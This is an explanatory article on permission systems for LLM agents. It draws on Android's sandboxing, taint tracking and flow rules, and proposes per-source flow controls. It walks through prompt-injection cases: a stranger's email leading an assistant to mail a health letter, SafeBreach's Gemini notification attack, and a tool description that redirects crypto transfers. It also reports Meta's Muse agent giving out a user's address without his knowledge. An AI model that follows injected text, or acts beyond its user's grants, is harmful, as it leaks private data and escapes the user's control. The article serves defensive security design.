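# Enforcing per-source permissions in LLM agents that mix private data and tool outputs

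## How phone permissions work, and what an agent's context is

A permission system lets the owner of a device decide which programs may use which data. On a phone, for example, an app needs the owner's permission to use the address book or the microphone. An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text in response to text. The model's output selects one tool after another until the user's task is complete. These tools can read mail, open files, search the web and send messages. The user therefore has to decide both what the agent may read and where it may send what it has read, because an agent that opens a medical letter in one step can send its contents to a stranger in the next.

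A *grant* is a user's decision that the agent may read data from a given source or send that data to a given recipient. A *source* is a place the agent reads from, such as a mailbox, a folder or a web page. To enforce grants per source, software has to apply each source's rules to the data that came from it, even when the model makes a mistake or someone deceives it. Phone makers have worked on controlling what apps can read for well over a decade. Their permission systems do little to control what an app does with data once it has it, but they show what enforcement requires.

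### Every app is its own system user

*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) describes the security design of Android, Google's phone operating system, and contrasts it with that of desktop computers, where a program normally runs with all the rights of the logged-in user. Ransomware on a desktop can therefore encrypt every file that user can change without breaking any rule of the operating system. An Android app has its own rights, which are few at first, and does not count as a fully authorised agent of the user.

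Android separates apps using a mechanism older than smartphones. Its kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, is Linux, which gives each person on a shared computer a numeric user ID and keeps their files and running programs apart. Android assigns these IDs to apps. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, each app also runs in its own process, a running program with its own private memory. If app A tries to read app B's data, or to dial a number without permission, the attempt fails because A's user ID lacks the right to do so. Because the kernel enforces this sandbox, it applies to apps written in any language, and an attacker who wants to escape it generally has to break the kernel itself.

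The compatibility rules in the Android Open Source Project's *9.2. UID and Process Isolation* require every manufacturer's devices to run each app under a unique user ID and in a separate process. The only exception is that apps signed by the same developer may share an ID.

Android makes and enforces security decisions at the process boundary, with very few exceptions, according to Mayrhofer and colleagues. By design, it does not rely on any boundary within a process, so a library inside an app can use whatever the app can use. This is a problem when an app has to handle untrusted material, such as the code in web pages that a browser opens. Chrome therefore renders web pages in an extra "isolated" process, which has no Android permissions and can reach only two system services. Google's engineers added a process to separate untrusted material from trusted material, rather than trying to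 separate them within the existing one.

### Declaring, asking and checking

A sandboxed app can do very little alone, so its developer lists the permissions it needs in the manifest, a file that comes with the app. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) includes part of WhatsApp's manifest as a sample, with lines for the phone's state, the camera and the internet. Listing a permission only requests it, and how Android handles the request depends on the permission's class. Mayrhofer and colleagues count five classes.

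| Class | How an app gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Automatically, at installation | Internet access |
| Run-time | The user agrees in a dialog | Location, contacts, camera, microphone |
| Special | The user switches it on in the settings | Installing other packages |
| Privileged | The manufacturer approves a pre-installed app | Carrier billing |
| Signature | The app has the same signing key as the component that defines the permission | Configuring the network |

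Run-time permissions, the class that people know as "permissions", date from Android 6. Before that, users saw the whole list at installation and had to accept all of it or not install the app, which Solanki and colleagues call "all-or-none access". Google dropped this system after research showed that people could not judge such a list before they had used the app.

Now the system shows a dialog while the app is running, and the app cannot alter its contents. Google wants the dialog to appear late. In an example from Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, an app that can send audio messages should request the microphone only after the user has opened the messaging screen and pressed the button to send one. According to AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of Android's own source documentation, the dialogs exist to confirm what the user already expects. For example,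 someone who has just pressed a button to find the nearest cash machine will expect a question about location.

For location, camera and microphone, the user can allow access only while the app is in use, allow it only this time, or refuse. An app is "in use" when it is on the screen or runs a service that shows a permanent notification. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, a one-time grant lasts while the app is visible and for a short period after the user switches away. If the app started such a service while it was on the screen, the grant lasts until the service stops. Other kinds of data, such as contacts, have no "only this time" option.

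If the user taps "Deny" a second time, Android stops showing the dialog for that permission. If the user withdraws a permission in the settings, the system ends the app's process. An app that nobody has opened for a few months loses its sensitive permissions automatically. Android also groups related permissions to reduce the number of dialogs. AICP documents that an app holding one permission in a group can, as a result, get another from the same group without asking the user. The system can therefore record a broader grant than the user approved.

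Android 17 narrows permission grants by tying them to a single user action. *Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) describes a button that developers can place in an app. Once the user has consented, tapping it gives the app their precise location for that session. Android 17 also includes a contact picker. Previously, an app needed permission for the whole address book to get one number. With the picker, the user selects specific contacts, and the app gets temporary access to only the fields it requested, such as a phone number (Android Developers).

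Android checks a recorded grant when an app requests protected data. An app's process can't directly access the GPS receiver or the contacts database, so it sends a request to a system service through Binder, Android's channel for calls between processes. The service does the check because the app's own code can't be trusted. The location service, for example, gets the caller's user ID from Binder rather than from the app, and looks up whether that ID has the location permission. If it doesn't, the app usually gets an error, but some failures are silent. An app that is allowed to use location only in the foreground simply stops receiving positions once it is in the background.

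Android repeats permission checks as an app uses protected data. For example, an app such as the address book offers its data to other apps through a component called a content provider. According to Android Developers, the system checks permissions when an app first retrieves the provider and again when it performs operations on it. The Android Open Source Project's *App security* adds that the checks happen at the lowest possible level, so that an app cannot bypass them.

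Phone permissions depend on running apps in separate processes and on a checkpoint that every access must pass, which security engineers call a reference monitor. If apps shared memory, one could read another's contacts directly, bypassing the checkpoint. Without the checkpoint, the system could only isolate each app completely or give it access to everything. With both, the system can identify the app making each request and the kind of data requested, and can refuse before granting access.

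### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. His example starts when a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

1. The agent's software puts together a list of text items: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder, and the user's request.
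2. It sends the list to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. Here the output is a call to the command line, with a command that prints the README file.
3. The software, which is ordinary code, runs the command.
4. It appends the call and the text of the file to the list.
5. It sends the longer list to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model's output is a message to the user.

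The model only produces text. When some of that text has the form of a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out, for example by opening a file or sending an email. The model whose output picks the next tool call is the *planning model*. The plain loop has only one model, so the planning model also reads everything the tools return.

A model's *context* is everything it receives for one response: the instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and tool results. Codex sends the entire history with each request to the model, and every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A file that the agent opened in its second step is therefore still part of the input in its fortieth, even if that step doesn't need it. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one user request, and the history eventually approaches the model's maximum input size. Codex then replaces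 the history with a shorter list that stands in for the conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes a summary that preserves decisions and open problems and leaves out redundant tool results. This process, called compaction, shortens the context but doesn't reliably remove private data, because a fact from a private file can survive in a summary whose wording no longer points to that file.

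In OpenAI's interface, each item in the list has a role (system, developer, user or assistant). Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the model should give to the content. Unlike Android's user IDs, roles do not keep the content of one item out of the processing of another. The design of the models makes such separation difficult, because they can relate every token (a word or fragment of a word) to every other token in the context. Anthropic counts n² such pairs for n tokens. This ability also makes an agent useful, since a model that could not relate the calendar to the clinic's letter could not find a date for the appointment.

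Codex informs the model of its permissions through a developer message in the context, which describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user. A sandbox outside the context enforces the restrictions, but it covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

Some tool calls only bring data in. An *outgoing call*, known in security literature as a sink, sends data to someone or changes something outside the agent. Sending an email is an outgoing call, and so is a web search, because the query goes to the company that runs the search engine.

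Incoming data can also carry instructions. *Prompt injection* is text, placed in data the agent reads, that gets the model to follow instructions from whoever wrote it instead of the user's. The name comes from SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field such as the name box of a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. An LLM has no separate input for data, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in December 2025 that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The agency's technical director for platforms research warned security staff not to treat the two attacks alike, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. On this view, prompt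 injection may never go away entirely, and defenders should work on limiting the damage it does.

### Ana's assistant

Ana has an assistant that runs this loop. It can read her health folder, her calendar, her incoming mail and the web, and it can send mail. She has made these grants:

| Source | The assistant may read it | The assistant may send its data to |
|---|---|---|
| Health folder | Yes | Her clinic |
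| Calendar | Yes | Her clinic and her employer |
| Incoming mail | Yes | Nobody named |
| Web | Yes | Nobody named |

One morning she asks it to book a follow-up appointment and to tell her employer when she will be away. The model first calls a tool to open the health folder, which contains a letter from the clinic with her diagnosis and a request to see her again within six weeks. It then calls another to fetch her calendar for those weeks. The assistant writes to the clinic, mentioning the letter and proposing three dates, and her grants allow everything in that email. The clinic's reply arrives in her incoming mail, next to a message from a sender she does not know. The assistant reads both and enters the appointment in her calendar. It still has to email her employer.

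By now the context holds Ana's request, the letter with the diagnosis, six weeks of appointments, the clinic's reply and the stranger's message. Ana wants to send her employer a one-line email saying she will be out on Thursday morning. The calendar entry is enough to write it, and her employer is allowed to see calendar data. But the model generates the email from everything in the context. Even without an attacker, it might add the reason for her absence because considerate people often give one. Or the stranger's message might tell the assistant to attach the newest letter from the health folder. On a phone, an app without permission to read health data would not have the letter in memory. Ana's assistant has it legitimately, because it needed the letter to book the appointment.

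*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of an agent to those of an operating system. The software that runs the agent's loop corresponds to the kernel, the tools to system calls, and the context to memory. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, because other people can manipulate it. A checkpoint like Android's would sit between the model's output and the execution of a tool call. The counterpart to Android's separate processes is less obvious. The paper examines four open-source assistants that run on the user's own machine: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, where one tool's results stay visible at every later step. The researchers found no deliberate attempt to keep the data apart, even in IronClaw, whose developers made security a main aim.

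Ana set permissions separately for four sources, but her assistant will write its next email from a single context, a list that contains data from all four. Which part of the phone model has a counterpart inside that context?

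## Why permission to read does not control what happens next

The checkpoint is the part of the phone model that carries over to Ana's assistant. But even on a phone, it only determines whether a program gets the data. Limiting what the program does with the data afterwards requires a different kind of control.

A *gate* controls whether a program may read data from a source. A *flow rule* controls where that data, and anything derived from it, may go afterwards. Security researchers call the enforcement of flow rules *information-flow control*. In the table of Ana's grants, the column on reading describes gates and the column on recipients describes flow rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, makes the same distinction. It calls for flow rules as well as sandboxes, because a sandbox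 controls only whether an agent has access to information. One of its examples is a rule that keeps location data off outside networks unless the data has been anonymised.

### Phones have gates but few flow rules

An Android app with permission to read the phone's location and use the internet can send the location to any server. The user sees a dialog about location access but none about internet access. *P-Box* (Becker, Breuer and Hollick, 2026) cites a count by Kollnig and colleagues in which 98.7% of apps had internet access. On iOS, every app has it.

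Data that an app has permission to read can also reach other companies and other apps. Many apps include advertising code from other companies, and this code shares the app's permissions. Journalists have found advertising brokers selling location data gathered this way to government agencies. Two apps can also combine their permissions. An app that can read contacts but has no internet access can pass them to an app that does. App stores publish labels describing how each app handles data, but developers write the labels themselves and the operating system does not enforce them.

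Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *TaintDroid*, measured how ordinary apps used this freedom. They modified Android to follow private data through running apps, using a technique called *taint tracking*: the system attaches a label to data when an app reads it and passes the label on to whatever the app computes from it. A TaintDroid label is a set of up to 32 markings, such as "location" or "contacts". When an app computes a value *a* from two others, *b* and *c*, the result carries the markings of both:

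τ(*a*) = τ(*b*) ∪ τ(*c*)

Earlier systems tracked labelled data through every machine instruction, which made programs 2 to 20 times slower. Android apps at the time ran inside an interpreter, a program that executes the app's code step by step, so TaintDroid could build the tracking into the interpreter and follow variables instead. It used coarser labels elsewhere, one for each file and one for each message between apps. These choices kept the slowdown to about 14% on a compute-only test. When labelled data reached the network, TaintDroid logged the labels, the app and the destination, but did not block the data.

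In May 2010 the researchers spent a little over 100 minutes manually using 30 popular apps, picked at random from 358 that combined internet access with permission to use the location, camera or microphone. TaintDroid flagged 105 connections that carried private data, and the researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate. The other 68 came from 20 of the 30 apps. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Only two of those showed a licence agreement when first opened, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. One app sent the phone's number and SIM card identifiers to its maker on installation, before anyone had opened it. The journal version, *TaintDroid* (2014), adds that a repeat in 2012 found a similar share of apps potentially misusing data.

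These apps did not need to bypass Android's permissions to do this. TaintDroid exposed the practice by tracking *explicit flows*, in which a program copies or transforms data into its output. It missed *implicit flows*, in which data only influences what the program does. Suppose an app sends a 1 if the phone is in Paris and a 0 otherwise. Neither digit is copied or computed from the coordinates, so neither carries a label, but the recipient still learns whether the phone is in Paris. Enck and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of their system.

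### Splitting an app to enforce flow rules

P-Box, a modified version of Android 15, blocks forbidden flows by dividing each app into several processes. The main part of the app cannot read protected data. To use location data, it starts a separate sandboxed process that has the location permission. The operating system keeps that process's result and gives the app a *handle*, tagged with the permissions used to produce the result. The app can pass the handle on but cannot open it.

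A second sandbox can open the handle only if it has all of those permissions. If it can also send data out, the user must have approved that exact combination in a dialog, for example sending the location to the internet. Becker and colleagues call this a flow permission. Their demonstration app has one, for sending contacts to the internet. The app can show the user's location on the screen but cannot send it anywhere, even though it has internet access. Reading the location requires no dialog because it cannot leave the app. An app that works only with local data would therefore interrupt its user less often than it does today.

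On a Google Pixel 9, starting a sandbox took about 73 milliseconds for the simpler of two types and 112 for the other, and each sandbox used more than 100 megabytes of memory. The researchers also recorded the permission checks of five popular apps and started one sandbox for every check. Memory use mostly stayed under 500 megabytes but peaked at 6 gigabytes, half of the phone's memory. They regard this as an upper bound, because many of the checks could share a sandbox. Developers would also have to change their apps. Converting an existing voice recorder meant changing 18 files, adding about a thousand lines and deleting as many. Google tried a narrower version, which gave advertising code its own sandbox, and is withdrawing it because few developers adopted it.

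P-Box does not prevent every leak. A sandbox can reveal information by when it finishes. If its code stops only when the phone enters a certain area, the app can detect when that happens. P-Box's threat model excludes such covert channels. P-Box also has no good solution for an app that looks up the opening hours of nearby shops. The app has to send the location to get a reply, so the user has to approve that flow, and the developer can then use the location for anything. Ana's assistant has this problem constantly, since much of its work is sending information to people.

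### The confused deputy

P-Box and TaintDroid both guard against an app's developers, but Ana trusts the developers of her assistant. The danger in her inbox comes from a stranger who has no access to anything of hers, so he needs her assistant to act for him.

A program that has permissions and uses them for someone who lacks them is a *confused deputy*. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. In his example, a compiler on a shared computer could write to the system's billing file because it ran with rights that ordinary users did not have. When a user told it to save output under that file's name, the compiler overwrote the billing records. In the words of *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), such a program cannot distinguish "which of its multiple authorities should be applied".

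*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a precise definition for agents. Let **R** be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

(user, resource) ∉ **R** but (agent, resource) ∈ **R**.

If an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent can open the personnel database but the employee can't, the agent should refuse. The system can enforce this by checking each request against the rights of the user who made it.

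That remedy does not help Ana. She may read her own health folder and send mail, so a check of her rights passes. The check does not cover the stranger, because his instructions arrived as text inside data, not as a request that the software could recognise as his. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a definition that fits this case better, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority towards the attacker's goal, so the agent is authorised but the use is not intended.

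*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such a case at a company. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but it cannot tell that a stranger's text prompted the call.

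### What a shared context changes

Taint tracking and split processes both depend on knowing which inputs went into a result. TaintDroid could trace them because a program's code names the variables in each operation, and P-Box relies on process boundaries. A language model has neither, since it computes each word from the whole context. Under TaintDroid's rule, the one-line email to Ana's employer, "I will be out on Thursday morning", would carry the markings of all four sources, including the health folder. Nothing inside the model keeps the sources apart, though researchers are working on ways to estimate which source shaped an output, even after the model has reworded the source.

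The other difference is that text from one source can steer the use of another. The wording of a message can determine an agent's next tool call, whereas a conventional messaging app stores and displays the message, and the wording does not normally change which functions the app's code calls. Developers have tried marking off untrusted text with delimiters and training detectors to find instructions hidden in it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have got past both, and the paper conjectures that they will always get past defences that rely on a model.

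In Ana's case, the stranger's message could lead to this:

1. The assistant calls the tool that reads incoming mail. Ana has allowed this, so the call goes through.
2. The stranger's message enters the context, where the clinic's letter already is. It asks for a copy of the newest letter in the health folder.
3. The model produces a call to the mail tool, with the stranger's address and the letter as an attachment.
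4. The software checks whether the assistant may use the mail tool. It may, because Ana switched the tool on so that the assistant could write to her clinic and her employer.
5. The mail server checks the account's credentials, which are Ana's own, and delivers the message.

Both checks worked as designed, but neither compared the email's recipient with the origin of its content. Ana's grants forbid this email because data from her health folder may go only to her clinic, and enforcing that rule requires the comparison. This is easy for an attached file, since the software can look up which folder the file came from. If the model types the diagnosis into the body of the email instead, the software has no folder to look up.

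Limiting the addresses the mail tool can write to would only partly help. If it could write only to the clinic and her employer, the assistant couldn't email the stranger, but it could still send the diagnosis to her employer.

### Three documented cases

The best-known recent case was a mistake. In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse, without Robb's knowledge, agreed a price with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address for the pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account to say that Robb was there, again without his knowledge.

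According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time, and Muse is designed to require approval for more sensitive actions. Meta's executives did not want it to ask about every small step, because people then approve requests by reflex. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote while Meta was still investigating that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on ones it already had. Either way, restricting access to the address would not have helped much, because an agent that arranges pickups needs the seller's address at some point. Robb needed a rule about who could receive it and when, for example only after he had confirmed the visit.

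In the second case, researchers demonstrated an attack. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, describes how its researcher Or Yair took control of Google's assistant Gemini on Android through notifications from WhatsApp and other messaging apps. The user only had to ask Gemini to read the notifications aloud and then reply to it. Yair could get Gemini to open a connected window in the victim's home, start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video, and store false information in its long-term memory. Reading notifications was a legitimate function, but the text in them made Gemini use unrelated tools.

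SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google in August 2025 and published it in June 2026. Google confirmed in November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier, which screens text for attacks, had stopped the techniques. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used them outside research. A better classifier makes hostile text less likely to steer the model, but it doesn't limit what the model can reach if some gets through.

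*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) also reports attacks by researchers on five open-source agents that operate a phone from screenshots: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent V3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The attacker needs an app on the phone. The researchers ran each attack 20 times per agent, on two phones with Android's normal protections in place. All five agents were vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, according to Antipov (2026), in *Прозрачность 2% — и телефон взломан*, and some attacks needed no Android permissions. Some showed the agent text that a person looking at the same screen would not notice. Others captured passwords and codes as the agent entered them.

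Agents that work from screenshots undo much of the separation between apps, because they take in whatever any app displays and can then operate all the others. An app with no permissions of its own can therefore get the agent to act for it in other apps. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tested six agents on 142 tasks in real Android apps, using hostile text that looked like ordinary phone content. The attacks succeeded in 40.4% to 66.9% of cases, depending on the agent.

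### Listing the possible flows

Anyone securing an agent or judging a product can start by listing every source and every outgoing call that can share a context. Each pair of a source and an outgoing call is a possible flow. P-Box's flow permissions are also pairs of this kind, but P-Box blocks each flow until the user approves it, while the plain agent loop allows every flow from the start.

Some outgoing calls are easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents, all of which involved a forbidden flow of information. In one, the programming agent Claude Code leaked secrets through a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted this one. Another attack planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later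 conversations to the attacker. Writing to memory should therefore be treated as an outgoing call, and memory itself as a data source, because reading from it brings old data into a new context.

In the list for Ana's assistant, the mail tool needs several columns, because her grants differ by recipient.

| Source | Mail to clinic | Mail to employer | Mail to anyone else | Web search | Calendar entry |
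|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health folder | Granted | No grant | No grant | No grant | Undecided |
| Calendar | Granted | Granted | No grant | No grant | Same source |
| Incoming mail | No grant | No grant | No grant | No grant | Undecided |
| Web | No grant | No grant | No grant | No grant | Undecided |

Ana has granted three of the twenty pairs, and thirteen have no grant. Strangers can write to two of the sources, incoming mail and the web, so text from either could trigger any flow in the table, including those from the health folder.

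The last column causes a problem because Ana never decided what the assistant may write into her calendar, and the calendar is also a source. If the assistant puts the diagnosis into the appointment's title, the next tool call that reads the calendar returns the diagnosis as calendar data, which her employer may receive. P-Box, for instance, would require a separate flow permission to write the user's location into the calendar. But the email that Ana wants also relies on data copied into the calendar. The date of her appointment came from the clinic's reply, which is incoming mail, and her grants let it reach her employer only because the assistant entered it in the calendar first. The software blocks both the diagnosis and the date if it keeps applying the original source's rules to data in the calendar, and lets both through if it treats everything there as calendar data.

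## Limiting which tools and sources the agent can reach

Ana's assistant doesn't need all the sources and outgoing calls in her list, and removing the unneeded ones removes forbidden flows without any rule about where data may go. Blocking either the source or the outgoing call is enough to stop a flow. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small malicious program that steals the private keys people use to log in to other computers. Without restrictions, the program read the key file and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the file but couldn't send it, and without access to the file, it had nothing to send.

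Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five places to apply it in an agent: the tools the model can see, the choice of tool at each step, the arguments of the call (such as a recipient or a path), the amount of data returned, and the rights a sub-agent inherits. Common toolkits apply it only to the first. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. All three limit which tools the model gets, but they don't authorise each call, with its actual arguments, before running it.

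### Confining the programs behind the tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as ones for reading files or fetching web pages. Many of these servers run on the user's computer with all the user's rights, the desktop arrangement that Android's designers rejected. AgentBound gives each server a manifest like an Android app's.

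The manifest lists capabilities such as reading files, connecting to the network or running commands. To define the set of possible capabilities, Bühler and colleagues matched 16 uses of agents from the research literature to Android permissions. They then compared these with macOS permissions, since MCP servers mostly run on desktops. They dropped permissions that only phones need, such as those for body sensors, and added desktop ones, such as those for environment variables, the settings through which programs often receive their access keys.

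The server's developer declares the capabilities, and the user grants them when the server starts. Each capability must then be limited to specific resources, such as a particular folder for "read files" or particular addresses for "use the network". The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that exposes only those files and connections. Because these limits are enforced outside both the server and the model, nothing written in the context can change them.

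The researchers had a language model write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Most developers never replied, 17 accepted the manifest, and 4 rejected it, so the paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 answers. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries. The container added a few hundred milliseconds when a server started and less than one millisecond per operation after that.

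In tests with malicious servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped attacks that tried to use a file, network address or command outside the server's granted permissions. It did not stop a time server whose tool description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. Both the time server and the separate wallet server that made the transfer stayed within their manifests. The attack worked through the model's context, where the time server's tool description changed the address the model passed to the wallet server.

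Ana's mail tool has the same weakness. It sends every email through a connection to her mail provider, so a network rule can't block emails to strangers without also blocking emails to her clinic.

### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

Online mail and calendar services usually have their own permissions. The user approves *scopes* through OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Each scope permits a set of operations, such as those for reading mail. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works out the smallest set of scopes for a task.

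MiniScope reads from each service's public documentation which operations every scope permits. A scope counts as broader than another if its operations include all of the other's. The names are a poor guide to this. In Google Calendar, the scope called "events.readonly" permits fewer operations than the one called "events.public.readonly". Several scopes can also permit the same operation, as happens for 24 of the calendar's 37, so taking the narrowest scope for each step and adding them up can give a larger total than necessary. MiniScope instead solves an integer program:

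minimise Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ, such that at least one selected scope permits each planned call.

Here *x*ₛ is 1 if the solver selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost is the number of operations that *s* permits. If two narrow scopes permit 4 and 5 operations, and a single scope that covers both calls permits 7, the solver picks the single scope.

The agent first submits its plan. If the plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, a dialog lets the user allow them always, for this session or once, or refuse them, much as commercial agents do. A checker outside the agent holds the real credentials. The agent has only a session token, and the checker forwards a call to the service if the grants behind that token cover it. If an email contains the sentence "Delete this email after replying" and the model adds the deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for permission to delete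 mail, even though the task was to answer an email.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, using requests generated by a language model. MiniScope made the agent 1–6% slower. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The researchers also ran MiniScope's solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in late 2025 and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, although scopes covering 32 would have been enough. Its interface described only read access, but the scopes also allowed changing and deleting mail.

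Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, points out that a task may have no single smallest grant, because two grants can both be enough for it without either containing the other. To read a project's description in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can get a scope with 286 operations in 10 services, some of which change data, or a read-only scope with 565 operations in 27 services. MiniScope's cost formula would favour the first, but someone worried about deleted data would want the second. Xu built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 30% and 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of those for Google. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

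The larger gap for Ana is that a scope for sending mail covers every recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that OAuth scopes cover an operation but not its arguments, and proposes authorising the two together, based on the wording of the user's task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for broader authorisation than the user meant. Zhu and colleagues considered limiting a permission to the recipient named in the plan, but left this as an optional extension because they expected people to start approving such detailed requests without reading them.

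### Granting part of a calendar or a web page

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a framework that checks the arguments of an agent's calls. Each permission pairs an action with a resource, and resources form trees. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days, so a user can grant "read" on June 2026 alone. The application's developer supplies the tree and a function that determines from a call's arguments which permissions the call needs. The user grants permissions in a dashboard.

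AC4A intercepts each call and subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs. It allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, if the agent requests events from 1 January to 15 February and the user has granted access only to January, 1 to 15 February remains and the call fails.

For browser agents, AC4A uses a configuration file to link parts of a web page to the same resources. AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page. This restores some of the separation between sources that agents lose when they work from the screen.

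Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on booking a flight with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. When the agent had permission only to read the June calendar, it could not see July or add an event on 29 June. It could not book a flight until the user approved that specific booking, or access the wallet until the user opened it. These case studies show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it would hinder users or allow actions it should block in everyday use.

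The most serious practical problem, according to the paper, is keeping the mappings up to date. A page element that matches no entry stays visible, so a redesigned website can expose what the old configuration hid. Permissions last until someone removes them, and a permission to change one event also lets the agent delete another on the same day. Even a correct mapping can reveal too much. For example, if an event in a permitted week is marked "weekly", the agent can infer that it happens again the following week.

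If Ana's mail service treated recipients as resources, AC4A could limit her assistant to emailing her clinic and her employer. A limit on addresses alone would still let the assistant send the diagnosis to her employer.

### How Android lets assistants act inside apps

Google has built a similar gate into Android. Through AppFunctions, available from Android 16, an app offers functions such as "create a note", which an assistant can find in an operating system registry and call. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* describes the callers as "trusted, system-privileged applications", and each needs a dedicated permission. In May 2026, only selected testers could use AppFunctions with Gemini. Google opened a developer preview in October (Diaz, 2026, *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*).

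The copy of Android's source code that the e Foundation keeps for its own version of the system contains a stricter check behind a feature switch. The assistant must also be on the device's allowlist, and the user can approve or refuse its access. The check takes as input both the assistant and the app it wants to use. A property that Google added in August 2026 lets an app declare that it supports this user control. According to Android Developers, the system no longer automatically grants assistants "always allow" access to those apps at installation.

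Starting with the release code-named Cinnamon Bun, Android hides the calling assistant's identity from the app being called. The app therefore can't apply its own rules to different assistants, so the operating system has to enforce any per-assistant rules.

A check on pairs of apps cannot fully govern one of Google's examples. In Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, a user asks an assistant to add the ingredients from a noodle recipe in Lisa's email to a shopping list. The assistant searches the mail app, picks out the ingredients and calls the shopping app. Android can check whether the assistant may use each app, but that check doesn't cover whether text from the mail app may go into the shopping app. The transfer is harmless in this case only because the text is a recipe.

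Gemini can also operate apps through their screens. It opens the app on a virtual display, taps through it and stops before checkout so that the user can confirm. *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) found that Google restricts this to an allowlist, with 114 apps in the stable version of Android and 20 more in testing. An August beta of Android added a settings page that lists the agents on the phone, according to *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026).

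Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* mostly recommends least privilege for apps that include a language model. It favors tools that do one thing, such as reading one type of setting, over a tool that can run any command. The app should hold as few Android permissions as possible, and the model should act with the current user's rights, never an administrator's. The guide also tells developers to ask the user before the model deletes data, buys something or sends a message, and to check every request again on the server.

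### Which of Ana's flows this removes

Thirteen of the flows in Ana's list have no grant. Her assistant doesn't need the web to book an appointment, and it only has to write to two addresses, so the system can block web access for this task and let the assistant write only to those addresses.

| Restriction | Forbidden flows it removes | Flows left |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold web pages and web search | Everything from the web; health folder, calendar and incoming mail to web search | 6 |
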